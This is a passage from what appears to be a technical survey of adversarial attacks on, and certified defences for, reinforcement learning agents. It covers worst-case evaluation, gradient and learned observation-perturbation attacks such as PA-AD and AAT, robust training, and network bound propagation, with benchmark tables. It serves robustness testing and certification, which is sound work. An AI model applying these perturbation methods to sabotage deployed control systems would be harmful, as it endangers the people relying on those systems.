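The gap can cover almost the whole range of returns. Suppose a sensor has one of 100 fixed errors, the environment starts in one of 100 states at random, and each error fools the agent in exactly one state. The worst-case return is 0.99, but the hull gives 0 because it allows a different error in each state.

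Grand-Clément proves that the hull is exact for an adversary that sees the current state and can choose again from $\mathcal{P}$ at every step. The bound is therefore exact for an attacker with live access to the sensor, who can change the error at any step, but not for one who had to set the error in advance.

The hull can also be exact for a fixed choice if the same choice happens to be the worst in every state. An example is an *r*-rectangular set, in which all states share $r$ distributions over next states, called factors, and each state and action mixes them with its own known weights:

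$$P(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_{sa}(i)\, w^i.$$

The adversary picks each factor $w^i$ from its own set. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the same next states are bad for the agent from every state, namely those with low future value. The adversary can then choose a version of each factor that is worst for all states at once, so ignoring the ties between steps does not change the worst case.

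If the reward also depends on the next state, the same destination can give a high reward from one state and a low reward from another. Grand-Clément's notes of November 2026 show that evaluating a policy is then NP-hard even with a single factor. In the proof, which was found with ChatGPT, the states are the members of a social network, and the adversary chooses one distribution $p$ from which the environment draws every next state. The agent earns 0 for moving between two friends and 1 otherwise.

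The adversary keeps the reward low by concentrating $p$ on a group of people who are all friends with one another. If the largest such group has $\omega$ members, the lowest expected reward per step is $1/\omega$, the chance of drawing the same person twice in a row from that group. Computing the worst case therefore means finding the size of the largest group of mutual friends, which is Fortnow's example of an NP-complete problem.

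Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that rectangular uncertainty sets are the only ones for which dynamic programming works whatever the rewards. It can also work for a non-rectangular set when the rewards don't depend on the next state, but then there is always a rectangular set that gives the same worst-case returns.

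### A single limit on the total deviation

The hardness proofs of Wiesemann and colleagues and of Goh use many constraints. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular $L_p$ Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study sets with only one, a limit $\beta$ on the norm of the difference between the whole table of transition probabilities and its normal values. This is like a total budget, except that the adversary divides it among states instead of steps. For any fixed division $b$, the set of allowed probabilities $\mathcal{U}(b)$ is rectangular, so

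$$R_{\mathrm{wc}} = \min_{\|b\|_p \le \beta}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}(b)} R(P),$$

where $R(P)$ is the policy's return under the probabilities $P$. Dynamic programming handles the inner minimum, but there are infinitely many divisions to search.

Kumar and colleagues argue that the 2013 proof does not apply to this case and call the problem "potentially tractable". Their argument removes one reason to think the problem is hard, but it doesn't provide a polynomial-time algorithm.

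They also show that the hull is larger than the original set by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of states. In ten dimensions, for example, a ball fills only 0.25% of the smallest box around it. The effect on the return can be much smaller than these volumes suggest. If small deviations in $n$ states each reduce the return in proportion to their size, the box allows at most $\sqrt{n}$ times as much damage as the ball. For 100 states, that is a factor of 10, and the resulting bound may or may not be useful.

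For general convex sets, Li and colleagues offer a slow randomised method that eventually finds the worst case and a faster method that stops short of it by an amount that depends on how far the set is from being rectangular. Both methods search only among allowed choices, so even an unfinished search gives an upper bound on $R_{\mathrm{wc}}$.

### Adversaries that cannot see the state

An adversary that doesn't know the current state also has to use the same choice for several possible states. In a random environment, this constraint makes it NP-hard to find the best list of choices to prepare in advance.

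A 3-SAT formula with $m$ clauses and $n$ variables again shows why. The environment first picks one clause at random. At each of the next $n$ steps, the adversary sets one variable by causing action 0 or action 1, and the state records whether the chosen clause is true yet. At the end, the agent earns 0 if the clause is true and 1 if not. An adversary that sees the state knows which clause to satisfy and always succeeds, but one with a prepared list always succeeds only if that list satisfies every clause.

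The environment for the earlier three-clause formula has at most 30 states, since each state combines one of three clauses, one of five positions in the run, and a record of whether the clause is true. The list 0, 1, 0, 0 violates one clause and gives an expected return of 1/3, while 0, 1, 1, 0 lowers it to 0. We can check a given list quickly by tracking the probability of every state from step to step, so the problem is in NP.

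An adversary may also see only part of the state, or a noisy version of it. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that planning with partially observed states is PSPACE-complete. According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, for several versions of the problem it is unlikely or impossible that a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a result within a constant factor or a constant amount of the best.

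Such an adversary must plan with a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. A version of the recursion still holds with beliefs in place of states, but even two states allow infinitely many beliefs. This difficulty disappears if the adversary can deduce where the agent is. In an example by Grand-Clément, the agent starts in one of two rooms and earns 1 at every step on which it stays in the same room. The adversary chooses the next room without seeing where the agent is. Because it knows the starting room, it can make the agent switch rooms at every step and keep the return at 0. If it had to choose rooms with the same fixed probabilities at every step, the agent's return would be at least 4.99 out of a possible 10 with a discount factor of 0.9.

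A short delay is also manageable. If the adversary learns each state and action one step late, its belief depends only on the last state and action it saw, so with 1,000 states and three actions there are at most 3,000 beliefs. The adversary must still find one perturbation that works well across all the states the agent may now be in. This is easy if there are only a few perturbations to compare, but with many it becomes the problem of the tampered camera.

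Anyone who only wants a guarantee can avoid these problems by assuming an adversary that sees everything, because a lower bound on $R_{\mathrm{wc}}$ also holds for adversaries that see less. But the bound may be too pessimistic, as it would be for a prepared list in the roadworks example.

### Choosing a policy against the best attack

So far the policy has been fixed. An agent that wants the best guarantee must solve

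$$\max_\pi \min_\nu\, R(\pi,\nu),$$

where $R(\pi,\nu)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ against adversary $\nu$. The inner minimum is the attack problem, which is easy when the states are few and the limits are separate for each state. The outer maximum can be hard even then, because false observations hide the state from the agent. If the adversary reports the same observation in ten different states, the agent has to choose one action, or one set of probabilities, for all ten.

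This is why McMahan and colleagues find the defence so much harder than the attack. An agent that knew the adversary's rule exactly would still face a planning problem with partially observed states. Finding even an approximately optimal defence is therefore NP-hard, and it remains so when both sides may use only rules without memory.

The defence becomes tractable if the agent sees the true state and the adversary can tamper only with other things, such as the agent's actions. Suppose the adversary may replace the chosen action $a$ with any action in a set $B(s,a)$. The agent's best guarantee then follows from a recursion with both a maximum and a minimum:

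$$V_t(s) = \max_a \min_{a^\dagger \in B(s,a)} \Big[\, r(s,a^\dagger) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a^\dagger)\, V_{t+1}(s') \Big].$$

The adversary sees the action before replacing it, so the agent gains nothing by choosing at random. McMahan and colleagues extend the method to attacks that alter the true state, and to attacks that alter the reward if it takes finitely many values. With a finite horizon, they can also compute the best defence in polynomial time when the adversary has its own goal rather than just trying to do harm.

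They tested a defence on the same lava grid they had used for their attacks. The agent knew which two regions were unguarded, and the computed policy avoided both, so it still earned the full return of 3 under the strongest attack. Avoiding them didn't reduce the return because one of the shortest routes happened to pass between the two regions. If every short route had crossed an unguarded region, the agent would have had to take a longer route or risk an attack.

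## Heuristic and learned attacks

The simplest way to study the worst case for a fixed policy is to attack the agent and average its returns. Up to sampling error, this average is an upper bound on $R_{\mathrm{wc}}$ for any attack that keeps every perturbation within the limit. Attacks differ mainly in how far ahead they plan. The oldest consider only the current step, some plan a few steps ahead, and the strongest recent ones usually train an adversary on whole runs.

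### Attacks on one step at a time

The first attacks on agents came from image classification. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a loss $J$ that is large when the network gives the agent's usual action $a_t$ a low probability. It computes how $J$ changes with each input and moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises it:

$$\delta_t = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(s_t, a_t)\big).$$

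This perturbation is the best possible if the two actions' scores are linear in the observation. In a ReLU network, the gradient is reliable only until some neuron switches between active and inactive. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes $K$ smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and moves any input that has passed the limit back to it. Oikarinen and colleagues used a ten-step version of this attack on Pong.

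These attacks need about $KT$ gradient computations for $K$ updates at each of $T$ steps, or 10,000 for ten updates at each of 1,000 steps. The computation does not grow exponentially with $T$ because the attacks never compare one trajectory with another.

When a robot sets the torque of each joint, an attacker has no single "wrong" action to aim for. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack instead pushes the agent's action probabilities as far as possible from their usual values. This can waste effort, since a very different action may do no harm.

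Other attacks use an estimate of future reward, usually the agent's own Q-network, to steer the agent towards the action with the lowest estimated value. That network may be unreliable on perturbed observations because it was trained on ordinary ones. The Robust Sarsa attack first trains a separate value function that changes little under small perturbations, then follows its gradient. Zhang and colleagues trained 30 such functions for each agent and reported the result of the most damaging attack. The computation during a run is still proportional to $T$, but training the value functions requires additional computation.

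Even accurate Q-values can mislead an adversary that will attack again later, as in the example with a safe and a risky state. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* uses a small environment to prove that other one-step attacks can fail for the same reason. We can add numbers to that environment. In the first state, the agent either stops and earns 6 or continues to a second state, where it earns 10 or 0. Under its random policy, it continues with probability 0.7 and then earns the 10 with probability 0.8, so continuing is worth 8 on average. Suppose perturbations can raise or lower the first probability by 0.2 and lower the second by 0.4.

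An adversary that discourages the better-looking action lowers the probability of continuing to 0.5. The second state is worth only 4 under attack, so the expected return is

$$0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times 4 = 5.$$

Since 4 is less than 6, the adversary should have made the agent continue more often. Raising the probability of continuing to 0.9 gives $0.1 \times 6 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.2$. An attack guided by Q-values makes the same mistake, because it compares 6 with 8. MAD could choose either shift, since both move the same amount of probability.

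### Choosing when to attack and planning a few steps ahead

An attacker who wants to go unnoticed may perturb only some steps. In 2017, Lin and colleagues proposed attacking when the agent strongly prefers one action, as measured by the gap between its highest and lowest action probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, the gap is 0.86 and the attacker perturbs that step. If they are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, the gap is 0.03 and the attacker waits. The rule requires one pass through the policy network at each of the $T$ steps, plus $K$ gradient computations at each attacked step.

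A strong preference suggests that the choice matters, but it doesn't show how much return is at stake. The rule may also miss an unremarkable step that leads to a dangerous state later. Sun and colleagues addressed this in 2020 by predicting the effects of several candidate attacks over the next few steps and choosing the most harmful. With $M$ candidates and a lookahead of $H$ steps, checking at each of the $T$ steps takes about $MHT$ predictions.

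He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, compared timed and untimed attacks on the game Breakout. A DQN that scored 356 without an attack averaged 34 under FGSM and 58 under a strategically timed attack. When the only limit is on the size of each perturbation, an attack can perturb every step, so a timed attack is unlikely to give the tighter bound. Timing helps when the number of attacked steps counts against a total budget.

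Weng and others developed a method in 2020 that plans through a learned model of the environment. The model, $\hat f$, predicts the next state from the current state and action. The adversary chooses a bad target state, such as a robot lying on the ground, and adjusts the next $H$ perturbations together to bring the predicted states close to it:

$$\min_{\delta_t,\dots,\delta_{t+H-1}} \sum_{i=1}^{H} \big\|\hat s_{t+i} - s_{\mathrm{target}}\big\|, \qquad \hat s_{j+1} = \hat f\big(\hat s_j,\ \pi(\hat s_j + \delta_j)\big).$$

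Each gradient update passes through $H$ copies of the policy and the model. Replanning at every step therefore takes about $KHT$ passes, or 50,000 for $K = 10$, $H = 5$ and $T = 1{,}000$. With $H = T$, this would become a search through the whole unrolled run, and prediction errors could accumulate over many steps.

A poor model weakens the attack but does not invalidate the bound, provided the return is measured in the real environment rather than predicted by the model. The choice of planning horizon $H$ is a greater limitation, because an adversary that plans five steps ahead has no reason to steer the agent towards a trap ten steps away.

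### Training an adversary on whole runs

Since the best adversary for a fixed policy solves a decision process of its own, ordinary reinforcement learning can search for it. Zhang and colleagues turned this into a practical attack. They freeze the agent, treat it as part of the environment, and train a second neural network as the adversary:

1. The adversary observes the true state $s_t$ and outputs a perturbation $\delta_t$.
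2. The program clips every number in $\delta_t$ to between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.
3. The agent observes $s_t + \delta_t$ and chooses an action by its fixed policy.
4. The environment returns a reward $r_t$ and the next state, and the program records a reward of $-r_t$ for the adversary.
5. After a batch of steps, a standard learning algorithm makes the perturbations that led to high adversary rewards more likely.

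The training then repeats with the updated adversary. It uses no gradients from the agent, so an attacker who can only run the agent can still do it. If the agent has a memory, Zhang and colleagues also give the adversary one.

Once trained, the adversary needs one pass through its network per step, or $T$ in all. Training on $N$ runs takes $NT$ steps, and the results depend enough on the learning algorithm's settings that Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 adversaries for each agent. Their ordinary Hopper agent took two million steps to train. If each adversary needed as many, 200 adversaries would take 400 million. In general, no polynomial in $T$ bounds the $N$ required. For example, if only one sequence of perturbations in a long run is bad, training is unlikely ever to find it.

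Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, HalfCheetah runs in a plane, and Ant has four legs. Their agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm. The table shows each attack's average return over 50 runs, with the same $\varepsilon$ for every attack on a given robot. In the snooping attack, the adversary trains an imitation of the agent and perturbs observations to fool the imitation. The last row comes from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, whose attack chooses a target action before searching for a perturbation.

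| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 4,472 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,486 | 5,261 |
| Gradient of the agent's value estimate | 1,464 | 3,424 | 5,761 | 4,934 |
| Snooping | 2,234 | 2,786 | 1,637 | 3,668 |
| MAD | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,836 | 1,759 |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 1,336 | 489 | 268 |
| Learned adversary | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
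| Learned adversary with target actions | 160 | 804 | −356 | −2,580 |

An attack that followed the agent's own value estimate did less damage than random noise on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, so an attack can use more information and still be weaker. Robust Sarsa made HalfCheetah and Ant almost stop, while the learned adversary made them move in the wrong direction, which earns a negative reward. An adversary can find this kind of failure by trying whole runs, but there is no particular reason to expect it from a rule for disturbing individual actions.

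The method is optimal only if training finds the best adversary, and with neural networks it often does not. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks for this reason. They tested seven kinds of agent on each of the four robots, and in 5 of the 28 cases Robust Sarsa produced a lower average return than any of the learned adversaries. Except through sampling error, a true worst-case adversary would never produce a higher average return than another attack.

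Picking the strongest of many adversaries can also make the reported return slightly too low. Suppose 200 adversaries are equally strong and the return varies between runs with a standard deviation of 500. An average over 50 runs then has a standard error of 71, and the lowest of 200 independent averages would be about 190 below the true value by chance. Evaluating the selected adversary on fresh runs removes this bias and gives a valid estimate of an upper bound on the worst-case return.

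### Choosing an action before a perturbation

For image-based agents, the adversary's network has to output a number for every pixel, which is 7,056 numbers for an 84-by-84 image. If the agent is deterministic, those numbers matter only because of the action they cause. The policy adversarial actor director (PA-AD) attack of *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* exploits this by dividing the work between a director and an actor.

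The director learns by reinforcement learning which action the agent should take in each state. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so this is a much smaller choice. The actor doesn't learn. It takes the director's target action $\hat a$ and searches for a false observation that makes the agent choose it:

$$\tilde s = \arg\max_{\tilde s \in B(s)} \Big(\pi(\hat a \mid \tilde s) - \max_{a \ne \hat a} \pi(a \mid \tilde s)\Big).$$

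Here $\pi(a \mid \tilde s)$ is the probability the network gives action $a$, and the deterministic agent takes the most probable action. If the largest possible difference is positive, the target action is in $\Gamma(s)$ and the agent takes it. If it is negative, no allowed perturbation can make the agent take that action.

When the policy is stochastic, the director chooses a direction for shifting the action probabilities, such as less braking and more acceleration, and the actor shifts them as far that way as it can. If the adversary's later behaviour is fixed, the expected return is linear in the action probabilities at the current state, so extending a shift that lowers the return lowers it further. For robots with continuous actions, the director picks a target action and the actor brings the agent's action as close to it as possible.

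The paper proves that the best director, together with an exact actor, is a worst-case adversary. The theorem covers fixed, memoryless policies in decision processes with finitely many states. But an exact actor must solve an NP-hard single-step problem, and the actor in the experiments only approximated the solution with one FGSM step. The director's learning problem is also as hard in general as the agent's own, so training may stop at a poor solution. The paper acknowledges both limits and claims optimality only for the formulation.

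The attack's upper bound remains valid even if the actor is inexact. The actor may fail to cause an action that is in fact possible, which leaves the director with fewer options, but it can never cause an impossible one. Each step requires one pass through the director plus the actor's gradient computations, so the computation for a run is still proportional to $T$. Unlike the earlier learned attack, this one requires access to the agent's gradients.

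The saving makes a large difference in Atari games. In the following table, both learned adversaries trained for the same number of steps, and each score is an average over 1,000 runs against a standard DQN. Values of $\varepsilon$ are in grey levels of an 8-bit image.

| Game | $\varepsilon$ | No attack | Make the usual action less likely | Lowest Q-value | Learned, every pixel | Learned, PA-AD |
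|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.05 | 21 | −14 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| Freeway | 0.08 | 34 | 12 | 15 | 34 | 9 |
| RoadRunner | 0.13 | 46,278 | 15,823 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 0.13 | 10,650 | 2,337 | 6,468 | 8,152 | 2,304 |

The adversary that chose every pixel had the right objective, but it barely harmed the agent in Pong and did not harm it in Freeway. Simple one-step attacks did far more harm. An attack with a shortsighted objective can therefore give a tighter bound on the worst case than one with the correct objective, because its search is easier to complete. PA-AD drove the agent's score in Pong to −21, the lowest possible, so that is exactly the worst case for that agent.

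These perturbations are smaller than one grey level, so an 8-bit image cannot store them. They show how sensitive the network is to its numerical input, but an attacker who can only alter a stored image's pixels would need a larger $\varepsilon$.

### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Training an agent to withstand a learned adversary usually means training two networks in turn, and the adversary's training needs extra runs. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, estimate the worst-case value from runs that the agent has already made. Their method, worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR-RL), updates an estimate $Q$ of the value of each action with the rule

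$$(\underline{\mathcal T}^{\pi} Q)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a' \in \Gamma(s')} Q(s',a')\Big].$$

This is the dynamic-programming recursion for a deterministic policy, written for actions instead of states. The agent takes action $a$, and from the next state onwards the adversary chooses from the possible actions. Liang and colleagues call this rule the worst-attack Bellman operator and prove that applying it repeatedly leads to the worst-case value, as with the recursion for states.

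For example, suppose an action earns 1 and leads to a state where the current estimates are 50 for turning left, 20 for staying put and 5 for turning right. The agent normally turns left, and a perturbation can make it stay put but not turn right. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the ordinary update gives $1 + 0.99 \times 50 = 50.5$ and the worst-case update gives $1 + 0.99 \times 20 = 20.8$.

To find the possible actions, the method computes lower and upper limits on the network's outputs, layer by layer, for all allowed perturbations at once. If the upper limit on one action's score is below the lower limit on another's, the agent cannot take the first action. For a robot with continuous actions, the limits define a range for each torque. Finding the limits takes only a constant factor more computation than running the policy normally.

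The limits may allow some actions that no perturbation can cause. In the example, failing to rule out a right turn would lower the update to $1 + 0.99 \times 5 = 5.95$. The exact solution of the recursion would still be a certificate, because extra actions can only lower it.

WocaR-RL approximates the solution by training a network, called the worst-attack critic, to match the updates on a sample of recorded steps. The network's estimate may be too high or too low in any state. For continuous actions, the method also approximates the minimum with 50 steps of gradient descent, which can leave the estimate too high. The critic's output is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on $R_{\mathrm{wc}}$.

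Liang and colleagues checked the critic by comparing it with returns under PA-AD as training progressed. They found that the two curves followed the same trend but had different scales, which they attribute to the usual rescaling of rewards during training. The shared trend supports using the critic to improve an agent, but it doesn't show that the critic's individual values are accurate. The returns under PA-AD are also only upper bounds on the worst-case return.

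During training, WocaR-RL favours actions with high estimated worst-case values and encourages the network to give similar outputs for nearby observations. It weights this similarity more heavily in states where the best and worst actions have very different Q-values, such as when the ball is close to the paddle in Pong.

The following scores are for the game BankHeist with $\varepsilon = 3/255$. The regularised DQN, from Zhang and colleagues (2020), is trained to keep its output stable under small perturbations. RADIAL is the training method of Oikarinen and colleagues.

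| Training method | No attack | Ten-step PGD | Make the usual action less likely | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 1,308 | 0 | 119 | 102 |
| Regularised DQN | 1,245 | 1,176 | 1,024 | 489 |
| RADIAL | 1,178 | 1,176 | 928 | 508 |
| WocaR-RL | 1,220 | 1,214 | 1,045 | 754 |

Training took about 18 hours with WocaR-RL, 17 with RADIAL and 35 with the regularised DQN. On Walker2d, the WocaR-RL agent earned 20% more reward under the strongest attack than an agent trained against PA-AD, with about half the running time and half the samples. The agent trained against PA-AD had learned to hop on one leg, while the WocaR-RL agent lowered its body. Liang and colleagues suggest that the hopping may reflect overfitting to one attacker.

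PGD was stronger than PA-AD against the standard DQN, as it also was in Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner at this $\varepsilon$. PA-AD was much stronger against the other agents in the table. Evaluating with only one of the two attacks would have been misleading for some of these agents.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Many attacks perturb all parts of the observation equally, although a robot may depend much more on some readings than on others. STAR, from Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, learns a mask that decides how much to perturb each reading in each state. The direction still comes from the gradient:

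$$\delta_t = \varepsilon\, M_{\mathrm{soft}}(s_t)\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_s J).$$

The mask gives important readings a weight of $\beta$ and the rest $1-\beta$. With $\beta = 0.75$, important readings move by $0.75\varepsilon$ and the others by $0.25\varepsilon$. The adversary trains the mask to reduce the agent's long-term reward, with an extra term that affects how predictable the agent's and the adversary's choices are. Concentrating perturbations is most useful when the readings share a limit, as under the $\ell_2$ norm. If each reading has its own limit, leaving one almost unchanged doesn't allow a larger change to another.

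The paper also derives conditions for a successful attack, but these don't usefully support the method. Both conditions depend on the sum, over all actions, of the change in the agent's action probabilities. Probabilities sum to 1 before and after the attack, so this sum is always zero. The "necessary" condition therefore always holds, and the "sufficient" condition holds only in degenerate cases, such as when the attack doesn't change the policy.

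The case for STAR therefore rests on experiments with two simulated four-legged robots. On Aliengo, with $\varepsilon = 0.025$, STAR lowered the average reward per step from 0.941 to 0.622, while the best of the other attacks lowered it to 0.674. On ANYmal, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, STAR lowered it from 1.141 to 0.714, and the best of the others to 0.782. The averages cover 20 runs. A run ends when the robot falls, so the reward per step doesn't count the reward lost by stopping early. The experiments compared STAR only with random noise and gradient attacks on single steps, so they don't show whether it is stronger than PA-AD or earlier learned adversaries.

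The advantage-based adversarial transformer (AAT) of He and colleagues makes a broader comparison. A transformer is a type of neural network that processes sequences, and this one chooses each perturbation from the previous states, actions and perturbations. It learns from recorded attacks. To favour the effective ones, it estimates a perturbation's advantage $A$, which is how much more damage it does than is typical for that situation. Large estimates are often errors, so the method uses

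$$\tilde A = \frac{A}{1 + \lambda |A|},$$

which is close to $A$ for small values and never exceeds $1/\lambda$ in size.

The table shows some of their Breakout scores, averaged over ten runs. In the last column, the attacker had no access to the agent and developed the attack on a substitute. TSGE is another attack trained with reinforcement learning.

| Attack | DQN, full access | PPO, full access | DQN, no access |
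|---|---|---|---|
| None | 356 | 427 | 356 |
| FGSM | 34 | 41 | 118 |
| PA-AD | 46 | 66 | 98 |
| TSGE | 6.4 | 34 | 44 |
| AAT | 6.6 | 6.9 | 28 |

AAT gives by far the lowest bound for the PPO agent and about the same bound as TSGE for the DQN with full access. When the attacker has full access, PA-AD does worse than FGSM in this comparison, although it beat one-step attacks on Breakout in its original paper. He and colleagues attribute this to PA-AD ignoring earlier perturbations. But if the policy is memoryless and each step has a separate limit, some worst-case adversary needs no memory, so ignoring earlier perturbations cannot be a limitation in principle. A history may still make a good attack easier to learn, and differences in training or in the norm could also explain the result. He and colleagues left out two recent attacks on whole trajectories, MBRL-Attack and CAAD, because the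 code for those attacks was not available.

Some new attacks are deliberately weaker than they could be. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, want an adversary that an agent can learn from. If a robot must cross a narrow bridge and the adversary hides everything it needs to see there, no amount of training will help. Their adversary therefore has to leave a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the normal and worst-case values within reach of an agent that adapts to the attack:

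$$Q_{\text{attack}}(s,a) \ge Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\big(Q_{\text{normal}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big).$$

If the normal value is 100, the worst-case value is 20 and $\alpha = 0.6$, a well-adapted agent must still be able to earn 68. In practice, the method estimates these values with neural networks and finds the largest perturbation size that appears to satisfy the condition in each state. It then picks the actual size at random, usually below that limit.

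On HalfCheetah, agents trained with $\alpha = 0.6$ did better across a range of perturbation sizes than agents trained at one fixed size or at random sizes. Agents trained at a fixed size were robust mainly at that size. The main tests used three training runs per setting. The attack in these tests follows the gradient at each step, so the results measure performance under that attack rather than in the worst case. The return under a reward-preserving attack is still an upper bound on $R_{\mathrm{wc}}$ for the largest perturbation size the attack may use, but the method intentionally keeps this bound loose.

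These studies use different agents, norms and opponents, so their results can't be used to rank current attacks. A tester doesn't need a ranking, because running several attacks on the same agent within the same limits and taking the lowest expected return gives a bound at least as tight as any single attack would.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

If an attack leaves the return unchanged, the agent may be robust or the attack may be weak. The following returns for Ant, all with $\varepsilon = 0.15$, show how much an agent's apparent robustness can depend on the attack. The regularised agent again learned to keep its output stable, and the last two agents also trained against an adversary.

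| Agent's training | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Regularised | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Regularised, with learned adversary | 5,359 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| With PA-AD adversary | 5,469 | 5,328 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

The regularised agent earned slightly more under the MAD attack than with no attack. It kept about 80% of its normal return under Robust Sarsa, but PA-AD brought its return below zero within the same perturbation limit. Because all three attacks were run on the same agent, its worst-case return is at most the PA-AD result, and testing with only MAD or Robust Sarsa would have overestimated it.

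An attack can fail for several reasons. A one-step attack may prevent an action that would have led to a trap. The gradient can be zero at the observation because the relevant neurons are inactive, even if a larger change within the perturbation limit would activate them and cause a bad action. A learned adversary may be trained with poor settings or never try the first few actions of the damaging sequence. Running the same weak attack more times reduces the sampling error but fixes none of these problems.

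Agents can also become robust to one specific attack. A Hopper agent trained against PA-AD averaged 2,521 under that attack but only 1,529 under the older learned adversary. Another agent, trained against the older adversary, averaged 1,772 under that attack and 1,232 under PA-AD. Each scored higher than the other under the attack it had trained against. Testing such an agent properly requires training new adversaries against the finished policy and including kinds of attack not used in training.

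Averaging returns over several attacks hides how much the strongest attack lowers them. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* uses the average return over five attacks to identify the most robust agents. For the regularised Walker2d agent, this average is 3,259, although PA-AD lowers its return to 1,042. The average is still an upper bound on $R_{\mathrm{wc}}$, but the lowest of the five returns is a tighter bound, so there is no reason to use the average.

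If the expected return rises under attack, or rises with a larger $\varepsilon$, the attack is weak. A tester can also plant a known weakness in a small environment and see whether the attack finds it. Passing these checks doesn't prove that an attack is close to the worst case.

Even if many different attacks fail, the results do not give a probability that the agent is safe. Treating the untried perturbation sequences as safe requires an assumption about where the harmful ones are, and an adversary has good reason to search where that assumption is wrong.

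## Searching only the actions a perturbation can cause

A certificate also has to cover the perturbations that no attack tried. If the agent has only a few actions, we can do this without searching over pixels. We rule out the actions that no allowed perturbation can cause at each step, then try every sequence of the remaining ones. Finding the exact set of remaining actions in state $s$, written $\Gamma(s)$, is NP-hard for a neural network, but a somewhat larger set that contains it can be computed quickly.

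### Bounding a network's outputs

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, valid for all allowed perturbations. A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show how. Suppose a sensor reads $x = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, so the network may receive any number from −1 to 3. The hidden neurons are

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

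The action "steer" scores $h_1 - h_2$, and "stay" always scores 0.5. Without a perturbation, "steer" scores $3 - 1 = 2$, so the agent steers.

IBP carries the range of the input through the network one layer at a time. The sum entering the first neuron lies between 1 and 5, so $h_1$ does too. The sum entering the second lies between −1 and 3, and the ReLU turns negative values into zero, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 3. The score of steering is then at least $1 - 3 = -2$ and at most $5 - 0 = 5$.

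The true range is much narrower, from 1 to 2, because the score is 2 whenever $x$ is positive and $x + 2$ when $x$ is negative. A score of −2 would require $h_1 = 1$, which happens only at $x = -1$, and $h_2 = 3$, which happens only at $x = 3$. IBP treats the two neurons as if they could have different inputs, and in a deep network this error tends to grow from layer to layer. IBP is fast, though, taking only about twice as long as running the network normally.

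Linear relaxations are usually tighter because they express each neuron's limits in terms of the input. They enclose every unstable ReLU between two straight lines. If the sum $z$ entering a neuron lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the upper line is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

For the second neuron, with $l = -1$ and $u = 3$, this gives $h_2 \le 3(x+1)/4$. The score of steering is therefore at least

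$$(x + 2) - \tfrac34 (x + 1) = \frac{x + 5}{4} \ge 1,$$

which is the exact minimum.

The maximum depends on the lower line. Fast-Lin, the 2018 method of Weng and colleagues, uses a line parallel to the upper one, here $h_2 \ge 3x/4$. The score is then at most $x/4 + 2$, which reaches 2.75 at $x = 3$. CROWN, a refinement from the same year, chooses the slope of the lower line separately for each neuron. In its usual form for ReLUs, the slope is 1 if $u$ is larger than $|l|$ and 0 otherwise. Here that gives $h_2 \ge x$ and a maximum of 2, which is again exact.

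A linear relaxation can also be looser than IBP. At $x = -1$, Fast-Lin's lower line for $h_2$ falls to −0.75, although a ReLU never outputs less than 0. Programs can compute both kinds of limit and keep the tighter one.

Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wrote out the Fast-Lin bound for a Q-network. It reduces the network to one linear function of the observation for each action. If that function has coefficients $a_i$, the worst perturbation within a box lowers it by $\sum_i \varepsilon_i |a_i|$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is the limit on reading $i$. The limits are set separately because positions and velocities come in different units. As a defense, their agent always took the action with the highest Q-value guaranteed by these bounds. In a simulation with 11 possible headings, this reduced collisions with pedestrians under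 both noise and gradient attacks. But Liang and colleagues point out that bounds on the current Q-values don't account for later attacks, so an action that looks safe may lead to a state that is easy to exploit.

### From output bounds to possible actions

Let $\underline q_i$ and $\overline q_i$ be the computed limits on the score of action $i$. The set of actions that may be possible is

$$\hat\Gamma(s) = \{\, i : \overline q_i \ge \max_j \underline q_j \,\}.$$

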